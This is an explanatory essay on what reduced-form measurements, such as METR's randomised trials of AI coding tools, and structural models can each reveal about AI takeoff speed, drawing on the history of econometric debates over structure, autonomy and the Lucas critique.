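# What reduced-form evidence can and cannot tell us about AI takeoff speed

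## What do "takeoff speed", "reduced-form evidence" and "structural model" mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems come to do a large part of the research that produces their successors. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow in that period. In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Those companies and their regulators would have to prepare quite differently for a takeoff of three months than for one of ten years.

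Nobody has yet observed a takeoff, so estimates of its speed draw on two kinds of work. The first, called "reduced-form evidence" here, measures what has happened so far, such as how much faster programmers finish tasks with AI or how quickly test scores rise. These measurements relate an outcome to its causes or correlates without modelling the mechanism in between. The second is a structural model, a set of equations for the mechanism itself, in which AI contributes to AI research and that research improves AI. Researchers work out what the equations imply under conditions nobody has seen, assuming that the model's parameters stay fixed when conditions change.

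### Where a takeoff starts and stops

Measuring takeoff speed requires a start and an end point. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson defines "readily" to mean that firms would profit from rearranging their work around the AI, that they could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough chips to run as many copies as the work needs. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The tasks need not actually have been handed over to AI.

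On this definition, Davidson gave even odds to a takeoff of less than three years and about 25 percent to one of less than a year, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. When Davidson counted only tasks within AI research, the chance of a takeoff under a year fell to about 10 percent, though both estimates rested on the same beliefs about AI. Davidson expected AI research to become automatable earlier than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than 20 percent of AI research, so a takeoff measured across all cognitive tasks would start when progress was already fast.

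Other forecasters use other milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the group's estimate for this period as 1.5 years at full speed, meaning that the lab divides its computing power as usual and no regulation intervenes. This doesn't mean the group expects a takeoff twice as fast as Davidson's three years, because the two estimates use different milestones.

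Some people define takeoff in terms of economic growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. By Davidson's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took about 19 years. Davidson's economic measure is the time annual growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* also uses "takeoff" in the economic sense. It compares economic indicators with trends fitted to data up to 2019 and grades them by how strongly they point to takeoff.

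Output and capabilities can grow at different speeds, and Davidson expected them to. He thought that if AI does what its developers intend, capabilities might go from 20 to 100 percent in about three years, while deployment went from 20 to over 95 percent of economic tasks in about ten. Physical inputs also hold output back. In the growth model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stay the same. But output could grow faster than capabilities if firms adopt more advanced AI with shorter delays. So "takeoff speed", without further qualification, should mean how fast capabilities grow, with growth in output treated as a separate and probably later event.

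### The units

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have built their own measures. A model's *time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more on the ECI than Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

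The quantities that produce these scores include algorithmic efficiency and research effort. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the same result takes half the computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly two and a half each year. *Research effort* is the combined input to AI research from human staff, AI labour, and computing power for experiments.

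An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If the elasticity of research output to staff is 0.5, ten percent more staff yields about five percent more research, as long as other inputs, such as chips, don't change. Percentage changes mean little for an index like the ECI, whose zero point is arbitrary, so Cunningham and colleagues take the exponential of the score before computing elasticities.

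### Four events that people confuse

The mildest of the four is that AI speeds up AI research. This is already happening, and AI now does some of the work with little help. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. A speedup may happen only once. If researchers become 50 percent more productive and stay at that level, progress gets faster, but that gain alone doesn't make it keep accelerating.

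Full automation is when AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues define a slightly different threshold, automatability, which is reached when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, without human help and at the same cost. People might keep their research jobs for some time after that because organisations change slowly or the law requires it.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing hardware. The growth rate itself must rise, regardless of who does the work.

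The last term is divergence, which means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is a property of equations, and physical limits would presumably stop growth well before infinity. Even in the equations, growth can accelerate forever without diverging. Suppose capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 24 months, so capability diverges. If the doublings instead take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), progress still accelerates forever, but the total time grows without bound, so capability is finite on every date.

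"Intelligence explosion" can refer to more than one of these. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for divergence, while Chan and colleagues use it for any AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less, which does not require divergence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". That last definition is awkward because exponential growth strictly means growth at a constant rate, and algorithmic efficiency has grown roughly that way for years. Two people who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely may only be defining the term differently.

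Full automation does not lead to acceleration if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. People take the step from automation to acceleration for granted more often than any other, as Good did. Consider a hypothetical company whose chips run one million AI researchers, in a field that has so far absorbed one million researcher-years of work. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles only when the accumulated work quadruples. The first doubling needs three million more researcher-years, so it takes three years. The same chips can then run two million researchers, but the next doubling needs another twelve million researcher-years, so it takes six years. Progress slows even though the research is fully automated. If the accumulated work only had to double each time, every doubling of efficiency would take one year. If it had to grow by less than that, each doubling of efficiency would take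 less time than the last.

The test in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays constant. Economists call the number of doublings in quality per doubling of effort the returns to research, or *r*. If *r* is below one, progress slows even under full automation, and if it is above one, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there and nothing else gets in the way. Other limits could get in the way, because experiments need chips and, as Chan and colleagues note, a training run can currently take three months or more, however many AI researchers are waiting for the result.

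The events need not come in order, either. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, acceleration depends on the strength of the feedback, and a strong enough loop could cross the threshold while people still do part of the work. The loop could also fall back below the threshold. If AI improves only some algorithms, progress may speed up and then stall on the part that AI cannot improve.

### Reduced form and structure

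In their original sense, both terms belong to the theory of systems of equations that economists worked out in the 1940s. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, explained it with the market for a crop. Buyers want less of the crop when the price is high, and more when their incomes are high. Farmers supply more when the price is high, and also when it has rained. In slightly simplified notation:

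demand: q = −αp + βi + u

supply: q = γp + δr + v

Here q is quantity, p is price, i is income and r, in this example only, is rainfall. The terms u and v stand for shifts that nobody observes, and the Greek letters are fixed positive numbers. Each equation describes the behaviour of one group, and the two together, with the distribution of the unobserved shifts, form the *structure*. Price and quantity appear in both equations because the market settles them jointly. Solving for each of them gives:

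p = (βi − δr + u − v) / (α + γ)

q = (βγi + αδr + γu + αv) / (α + γ)

This is the *reduced form*, in which each equation has one outcome on the left and only factors from outside the market on the right.

An economist with long records of rain, incomes and harvests can estimate the reduced form without knowing anything about farmers and buyers separately. The number in front of rainfall, αδ/(α + γ), will predict sales after a wet spring, but it combines how farmers respond with how buyers respond. If the government fixes the price, that number no longer applies, because the amount farmers offer then changes with rainfall by δ alone. The supply equation still holds. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) explains that both forms can describe causes, but that they differ in what they hold constant. *Structural vs. Reduced Form* (Haile, 2021) states that a reduced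 form can answer "what if" questions as long as the change in question does not alter how outcomes depend on outside conditions.

Economists settle for the reduced form because data alone do not reveal structure. Without rainfall and income in the example, no number of observations of price and quantity can pin down either curve, as Koopmans shows, because suitable mixtures of the two equations fit the data just as well. Putting rainfall back lets the economist estimate the demand curve, but only by assuming that rain does not change what buyers want. Recovering structure requires assumptions like this one, and they may be wrong.

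Economists today use both terms more loosely. "Reduced form" commonly covers estimates made with little explicit theory from experiments, or from events that resemble experiments. "Structural" covers work that estimates the parameters of a fully specified model of behaviour. In *Structural Models*, Galiani and Pantano (2021) think "design-based" and "model-based" would be better names. Haile calls most current uses of "reduced form" in applied economics "either wrong or logically incoherent". The complaint has merit, because even a randomised trial needs some model behind it to support a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

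That is a good reason to treat the two as ends of a range. Chetty's *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* describes work in the middle, which uses theory to derive a formula for a policy's consequences. The formula needs only a few measurable elasticities, so researchers don't have to model everything that determines them. Cunningham and colleagues' work on AI is partly of this kind. They do not claim to know how AI capability turns into research, but argue that one may be able to measure the elasticity without knowing.

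A piece of work is nearer the structural end if it claims to describe something that stays the same when the environment changes, which is how Galiani and Pantano define structure. Todd and Wolpin (2023) call this invariance critical for evaluating a programme that nobody has tried. AI research done mostly by AI is an untried programme in this sense.

Suppose researchers run a trial in which engineers with an AI assistant finish their tasks in a third less time, so that nine hours' work takes six. The *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises a person's output, is 1.5 when measured by speed. Random assignment makes this result trustworthy for those engineers, those tasks and that assistant, even without an explanation of why the assistant helps. But a modeller who wants to know what follows if AI does every task cannot use the 1.5 directly, because there would be no engineer left to speed up.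 The modeller needs to know how much research effort a more capable AI adds, how far more effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the work. The trial helps estimate the first of these at best. Estimates of the others also have to come from today's labs, where people still choose most of the problems and check much of the work. The modeller therefore has to judge which of today's measurements should still hold when AI does most of the research.

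## Why can a well-measured relationship fail when conditions change?

Economists faced this difficulty in the 1930s, when they began to fit equations to whole economies, and governments wanted to know what untried policies would do. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum about one such effort, Jan Tinbergen's study of business cycles for the League of Nations. Frisch argued that equations that fit the past equally well can differ greatly in *autonomy*, his term for how much conditions can change before an equation stops holding.

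In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain autonomy, the degree to which a relationship holds when other parts of a system change. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can work out very accurately how fast it goes for each position of the accelerator pedal. That relationship is enough to drive at a chosen speed on that road, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car wears out or changes. The laws of friction are more autonomous because they describe one part of the mechanism whatever happens to the others.

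A relationship is more autonomous the more kinds of change it would survive. Combining several relationships into one usually makes the result less autonomous than any of them, and never more, because it can fail when any one of them does. Every reduced form is such a combination, so in the crop market described earlier, the measured effect of rainfall on sales would no longer hold if either farmers or buyers changed how they behave.

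Autonomy also depends on the change being considered. Leonid Hurwicz made this part of the definition in 1962, arguing that an equation is structural only relative to a stated class of interventions. The farmers' supply equation would still hold under a price control, but drought-resistant seed would change it.

A relationship with very little autonomy can still hold for decades if nothing disturbs it. Suppose output is y = 2a + 3b, and the inputs a and b have always been equal. Then y = 5a fits every observation perfectly and will keep forecasting well as long as the inputs stay equal. But adding one unit of a alone raises output by two units, not the five that y = 5a predicts. In Haavelmo's version of this problem, the inputs all followed fixed paths over time. Staff, chips and spending at AI companies have likewise risen together.

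Researchers can't estimate an input's effect from data in which it never varied, however powerful the input is. Haavelmo therefore separated a factor's potential influence, meaning what would happen if it changed, from its factual influence, meaning how much of the observed variation it accounts for. Researchers who keep only the factors with factual influence get a simple equation that fits well, but they may have dropped the part of the theory that would explain why the equation later fails.

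### Predicting a tax that nobody has tried

In 1953 Jacob Marschak, an economist at the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago, asked what a government needs to know before it imposes a tax. Take a monopolist who faces the demand curve p = 10 − q, has no costs, and pays a tax of t on each unit sold. Its profit is (10 − q − t)q, which is highest when

q = (10 − t) / 2.

If the tax has varied over the years, an official can plot sales against the tax. The points lie on a line that starts at 5 units of sales when the tax is zero and falls by half a unit for every unit of tax. The official can use the line to predict sales at other tax rates without knowing that the firm is a monopolist or what a demand curve is.

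If the tax has always been zero, the records show five units sold at a price of 5 every year. No statistical method can estimate the effect of a tax from them. But someone who knows the demand curve and that the firm maximises profit can solve the firm's problem with t = 2 and find that sales will fall from 5 to 4 and the price will rise from 5 to 6.

One could learn about demand from past variation in the firm's costs, if it had any. A cost of c per unit reduces profit exactly as a tax does, so sales are (10 − t − c)/2, and a year in which costs were 2 shows what a tax of 2 would do. Heckman stresses this step because it is easy to overlook. Even a correct structural model cannot predict the effect of a new policy unless someone can link the policy to something that has varied before. If a government began to set taxes at random in an economy where nobody had ever faced uncertainty about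 taxes, there would be no such link in past data. Research done entirely by AI may be partly like changes we have seen before, as the tax of 2 is like a cost of 2, and partly without precedent, like the random tax. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is over how far the precedents apply.

Marschak also assumed that the equations were straight lines, so a few observations would be enough to determine each whole line. If the true curve bends outside the range of past data, the prediction for a large tax will be wrong even if the rest of the theory is right.

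The regression can fail too, even when the tax has varied widely. Suppose rivals with no costs can enter the market. Competition pushes the price down until it just covers the tax, so buyers take 10 − t units. Each unit of tax now reduces sales by one, which is twice the measured effect. Suppose instead that the law caps the monopolist's price at 4. The firm then sells six units whether the tax is 0 or 2, so the tax has no effect on sales.

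| Market | Sales with no tax | Sales with a tax of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 5 | 4 |
| Free entry | 10 | 8 |
| Monopoly with price capped at 4 | 6 | 6 |

The demand curve is the same in every row. More data from the monopoly years would have made the estimate of −1/2 more precise but no less wrong in the other two markets.

A government doesn't always need the whole structure, though. If the tax has varied and the government only wants as much revenue as possible, the regression line is enough. Revenue is t(10 − t)/2, which peaks at 12.5 when the tax is 5. To find out how much a given price rise would hurt buyers, the government needs the demand curve but can ignore how the firm behaves. In both cases, it estimates only the combinations of parameters that its decision depends on, a principle economists call Marschak's maxim. The sufficient-statistics formulas mentioned earlier are based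 on the same idea.

### When people respond to the policy itself

By the 1960s, economists were using models with many equations to compare national policies. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so the models implied that a government could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting more inflation. Robert Lucas disputed this in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), arguing that simulations with these models could, in principle, provide no useful information about the consequences of different policies.

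Suppose that unemployment is 6 percent when inflation matches what people expected, and that it falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. This could happen because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products and hire more people. If everyone always expects 2 percent inflation, unemployment will be 6 percent in years with 2 percent inflation and 4 percent in years with 6 percent inflation. A government that sees this pattern may decide to hold inflation at 6 percent. Unemployment falls to 4 percent at first, but once people come to expect the higher inflation, it returns to 6 percent while inflation stays high. Economists had measured the relationship correctly, but it held only while expectations stayed the same, and the policy changed them.

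Lucas made the same point about how much people spend out of their income. On Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share, k, of the income they expect to last, and ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist who sees only total income will find that one extra dollar of it goes with this much extra spending:

k × L / (L + T)

Here L is the variance of lasting income and T is the variance of temporary income. With k = 0.9, L = 2 and T = 1, people appear to spend 60 cents of each extra dollar. If work becomes less steady and T rises to 4, the figure falls to 30 cents, even though the share k is unchanged and every household still follows the same rule. A conference discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* made the more general point that the link between the past and a new economic regime may be a parameter, rather than the expected outcome for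 a given value of the cause.

Lucas did not deny that the big models forecast well, but he thought much of their success came from practices that had little to do with the official theory. Forecasters ignored data from before 1947, although more data should have helped if the parameters were really fixed. They re-estimated their equations often, and when an equation's predictions had been too high for several periods in a row, they shifted it down. These habits make sense if the parameters drift. They keep next quarter's forecast close to the truth, even though uncertainty about the distant future grows without limit. So a good short-term record provides no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. The same would apply to a trend line that has predicted next year's AI systems well.

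It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, which many economists took as confirmation of Lucas's argument, but oil and other supplies were also disrupted in that decade. Heckman, citing work by the economist Ray Fair, concludes that those supply shocks definitely upset the fitted relationships, but that evidence for shifts caused by policy is "at best mixed". Lucas himself expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. Even if theory implies that a relationship will shift, it may shift too little or too late to spoil a particular prediction. One has to estimate the size of the response to know whether the prediction will fail.

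### Why many economists distrust structural models

Structural models also have a serious problem, because they rely on assumptions that the data cannot check. Estimating demand in the crop market took one such assumption, but a model of a whole economy needs many, about which variables to leave out of which equations. T.C. Liu argued in 1960 that theory gave no good reason for most of these omissions, and that once the missing variables were put back, the data could no longer distinguish the equations from one another. In 1980 Christopher Sims called the assumptions "incredible".

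Heckman explains that when assumptions are only just strong enough to pin down the parameters, every such set of assumptions fits the data equally well, so no test can distinguish between them, however much data there is. For example, a monopolist's records might show five units sold at a price of 5. Two different firms would produce these records: one with no costs that faces demand of p = 10 − q, and one with a cost of 2.5 per unit that faces demand of p = 7.5 − q/2. With a tax of 2 per unit, sales would fall to 4 in the first case and 3 in the second. An economist who assumed the wrong cost would get a precise but wrong prediction, and nothing in the records would reveal the error.

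By the mid-1960s, in Heckman's account, economists widely regarded the Cowles programme as an intellectual success and an empirical failure. Its models' parameters changed when researchers re-estimated them over different periods, and naive forecasts often beat the models. Heckman, who is sympathetic to the structural approach, concedes that economic data have not yielded many stable structural parameters. Rust (2014) also wants economists to use theory, but warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that it "is not a panacea".

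Robert LaLonde's 1986 study pushed many economists towards experiments. A trial had offered job training to some disadvantaged workers, chosen at random, so researchers knew the true average effect. LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with workers from national surveys and applied the standard statistical corrections. The corrected estimates differed widely from one another and from the trial's result. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) describes how this helped turn economists against formal modelling, though LaLonde had mostly tested statistical adjustments, not full models of behaviour. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke announced a "credibility revolution" built on experiments and on events that resemble them.

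Later studies of methods without randomisation had more mixed results. For another training programme, these methods came close to the trial's results when researchers used the same survey for both groups, compared people in the same local labour market, and had detailed data on why people joined. For flip charts in schools, the trial found an effect of about zero, but a comparison of changes over time in schools with and without the charts did not reproduce that result.

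Random assignment gives strong evidence of what a programme did, because it rules out systematic differences between the people who got the treatment and those who did not. But it does not show whether the effect would be the same under next year's conditions, which is the question that matters for takeoff speed.

### Taking a trial somewhere else

Angus Deaton, an economist who has written critically about trials in poor countries, objects that the average effect in a trial does not show why a treatment worked. Suppose a tutoring programme raises test scores by ten points for pupils who get no help at home and does nothing for the rest. In a school where half the pupils get no help, a trial will find an average gain of five points. In a district where only a fifth get no help, the average gain will be two. Both averages are correct, but to predict one from the other, a researcher has to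 know that the gain depends on help at home and what share of pupils get that help in each place.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes a similar argument using a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The programme gave mothers advice and extra food for their children, and it appeared to work, but a version in Bangladesh did much less. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households the husband bought the food and the mother-in-law decided who ate it, so educating mothers had little effect. The programme depended on mothers controlling the food, which they did in Tamil Nadu without anyone having to think about it.

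Scale can also change conditions. In the 1980s a trial in Tennessee found that young children learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes statewide in 1996, and needed so many teachers at once that it hired thousands without full credentials. The gains were hard to detect. The Tennessee trial was too small to affect the supply of teachers, so it couldn't have shown what would happen when every school wanted more of them.

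Trials are also narrow because they are expensive. Todd and Wolpin point out that most test a single version of a programme for a limited time. A government therefore has no measurement of what would happen if it doubled the payment or kept paying the same amount for ten years.

### Checking predictions against what happened

Trials can't cover untried conditions, and structural models rest on assumptions that may be false, so it makes sense to test the models' predictions against outcomes. A good fit to the data used to build a model is weak evidence that the model is right, because modellers usually revise their models until they fit. Todd and Wolpin recommend holding back part of the data during this process. When the held-back part is one arm of a randomised trial, a failed prediction must come from an error in the model, since random assignment makes the two groups alike in other respects.

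In one of the earliest tests, Daniel McFadden and colleagues collected data on how several hundred commuters around San Francisco travelled to work before the BART rail system was fully running. They modelled each person's choice among cars and buses as a response to features such as time and cost. BART would also have a travel time and a fare, so the model could treat it as a new combination of familiar features. The model predicted that BART would carry 6.3 percent of commuters, and the actual figure was 6.2 percent. McFadden later acknowledged that a match this close involved some luck, but the official forecast of 15 percent was more than twice the actual figure.

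In 1985, David Wise ran a similar test using data from a trial of rent subsidies. He fitted a model of housing demand only to families without the subsidy, used it to forecast the subsidy's effect, and compared the forecast with the trial's result. According to Todd and Wolpin, few other researchers used the method over the next two decades.

Researchers can predict the effect of a subsidy using data from before it existed. Todd and Wolpin explain this with a hypothetical welfare benefit for women who don't work. Take a woman who has $200 a month from sources other than work and could earn $500. A benefit of $150 would give her a choice between $350 without work and $700 with it. A woman with $350 from other sources and a possible wage of $350 already faces the same choice. If the two women have similar preferences, the second woman's choice can show how the first would respond to the benefit.

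In this example, the method fails if the data include no women with the right combination of income and wage. It also fails if people feel ashamed to claim welfare, because then $350 that includes a benefit is worth less to them than $350 from elsewhere. And if working women could keep part of the benefit, the new choice might not match any existing one, so the researcher would need stronger assumptions about preferences.

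Todd and Wolpin tested this approach in 2006 on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school. The government had randomly chosen which villages got the payments first. Todd and Wolpin built a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children, and fitted it without any data on families receiving payments. They could still predict the payments' effects because children's wages varied, so families were already giving up different amounts of income to keep a child in school, and a payment for attendance changes the same trade-off. The predicted effects on schooling were similar to those in the trial. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to find a different payment schedule that would have produced more schooling at a similar cost. The trial alone could not have shown this because it tested only one schedule.

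Other models have done worse. In the 1970s several American trials tested a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings and withdraws the money gradually as people earn more. Todd and Wolpin cite a review by Gary Burtless, which found that working hours responded somewhat more strongly to tax rates in estimates from outside the trials than in the trials themselves. But problems with the design of the trials made it unclear which estimate was better.

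Predictions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 1994, failed much more clearly. Economists had made them using detailed structural models of production and trade in each country. In 2005 Timothy Kehoe compared some of these predictions with what happened. One prominent model had predicted that Mexico's exports would rise by about 51 percent relative to the size of its economy, but between 1988 and 1999 they rose by about 241 percent. Mexico's currency crisis in those years explains some of the difference, but Kehoe found that much of the growth came in goods the countries had hardly traded before. The models mostly scaled up existing trade, so they were of little use for predicting trade in goods that started near zero.

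These are only a few cases, and researchers may be more willing to publish a model that passes its test. In these cases, though, the good predictions drew on similar choices people had already made. Commuters had already traded time against money, and Mexican parents had already weighed school against a child's wage. The trade models had equally detailed equations, but no past variation that resembled the most important change.

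### When a reduced-form estimate should carry over

A reduced-form estimate needs less to stay the same when people use it only to forecast. If nobody intervenes, and whatever produced the past pattern continues, the pattern should continue too. Predicting the effect of a new change is harder. An estimate should carry over to the new conditions if:

- the cause has already varied in the data for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and its new value is within or close to the range seen before;
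- any other causes that moved with it will keep doing so, or the estimate already separates their effects;
- the change leaves the rest of the mechanism alone, including the rules, the technology and whoever makes the decisions;
- people keep the same aims and expectations, or change them too little or too slowly to matter over the period in question;
- the new setting has the same mix of whatever makes the effect larger or smaller, or researchers have measured the difference and can adjust for it;
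- the things that stayed fixed during the study, such as prices and the supply of other inputs, will stay fixed when the change applies to everyone.

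## How much does AI speed up the people who use it?

Most of the evidence comes from studies of software developers. In controlled experiments, developers have usually finished tasks faster with AI, though a few experiments showed no clear difference, according to the summary of earlier research in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). The results are hard to combine because researchers measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 productivity-related measures across studies of AI coding assistants, while a typical study used about five.

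Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, saw two problems with earlier studies. Some used artificial tasks. In a 2023 experiment, developers using AI wrote a basic web server 56 percent faster, but few programmers spend much of their time on such servers, and the AI had probably seen many of them in training. Other studies followed people at work and counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, which rose by 14 to 51 percent. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and developers may split one change into several.

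### A trial of early-2025 tools

METR ran a randomised trial on developers' real work. The 16 developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers recorded their own hours, including time spent on corrections after a colleague had reviewed the code.

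The trial ran from February to June 2025. Developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, and METR (2026) later reported a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer. The difference in average times was larger, at 34 percent, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers adjusted for that using the developers' own forecasts.

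Neither the developers nor outside experts had expected this result. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing the study they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts who knew the study's design predicted even larger cuts, of 39 percent among those in economics and 38 percent among those in machine learning. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

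The 19 percent slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI. Developers could ignore it when they thought it wouldn't help, and in the labelled screen recordings they didn't use it in about 16 percent of the tasks where it was allowed. If they had always known when AI would save time, and used it only then, having the option would not have slowed them down. So either they misjudged when to use it, or they accepted slower work because it was easier. Some did report that working with AI took less effort.

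The recordings also show where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking what came back. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five:

- developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help;
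- they already knew their projects very well;
- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI was unreliable;
- it lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had picked up over the years.

Several of these don't apply to someone starting a small program from scratch, and the researchers warned against generalising to such cases.

The result also comes from tools that developers have since replaced. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (Anthropic, June 2026), reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks. The trial is good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, which may well still be true, but it is weak evidence about whether AI slows anyone down in late 2026.

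### Why METR distrusted its second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, which METR began in August 2025. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the published data by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates that the whole sample took 6 percent less time with AI.

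Both of METR's intervals include zero, but METR worried most about which developers took part, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. By late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to join the trial because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. If those who refused are the ones who gain most from AI, the average speedup among those who remain is too low.

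Developers who did take part could also hold tasks back. Between 30 and 50 percent told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A developer might have one such task and four others that take 2 hours each with or without AI. Together, the five would take 28 hours by hand and 10 hours with AI. If the developer held back the 20-hour task, the other four would take 8 hours either way, and the trial would find no effect.

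Developers also abandoned some tasks after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were mostly long, the average time without AI comes out too short, and AI again looks less useful than it is. METR judged this a smaller problem than the missing developers and withheld tasks. But abandoned tasks make the two groups differ in a way that random assignment is supposed to prevent, whereas withheld tasks only narrow the set of tasks that the trial covers.

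METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. That shouldn't change how much AI speeds up a given task, but it gave people less reason to accept working without AI, so it probably made the selection bias worse. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut.

It is less clear which way the last problem biases the estimate. Developers had begun to give work to AI agents that run for long stretches on their own, and to do something else in the meantime. For example, a task might take 50 minutes by hand, but with AI take 20 minutes of instruction and checking and 40 minutes of an agent working alone. A developer who spends those 40 minutes on another project might record 20 minutes for the task, which makes AI look two and a half times as fast as working by hand, or 60 minutes, which makes it look slower.

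METR concluded that its estimates are probably lower bounds. It thought AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered the trial only very weak evidence of how much more.

This argument relies on developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in the first trial. The people who refused to work without AI may have been the most enthusiastic about it without gaining the most from it. TFD's reanalysis gives some evidence that expectations help predict actual savings. AI cut developers' time by 12 percent on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing, and that the missing ones had gains like the largest in the data. This gave a time saving of about 20 percent, which means developers worked about 1.25 times as fast. But the trial has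 no data on the tasks that developers kept out of it, and AI may have sped up some of these, like the 20-hour job, far more than any task in the sample.

### Why trials get harder as AI gets better

Suppose that AI makes someone *u* times as fast, and that a trial forbids AI on half of that person's tasks. A task that takes one hour with AI takes *u* hours without it, so the average task in the trial takes (1 + *u*)/2 hours. Joining the trial therefore adds 10 percent to the person's working time if *u* is 1.2, and 150 percent if *u* is 4. Either the researchers pay for the extra hours or the participants put up with them.

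People who gain a lot from AI therefore have the most reason to avoid a trial, and their absence can hide growth in uplift. Suppose half of all developers have an uplift of 1.1, while the other half's uplift grows from 1.5 to 3 over a year. At first everyone takes part, and the trial measures an average of 1.3. A year later the second half refuses, so the trial measures 1.1 even though the true average has risen to about 2.

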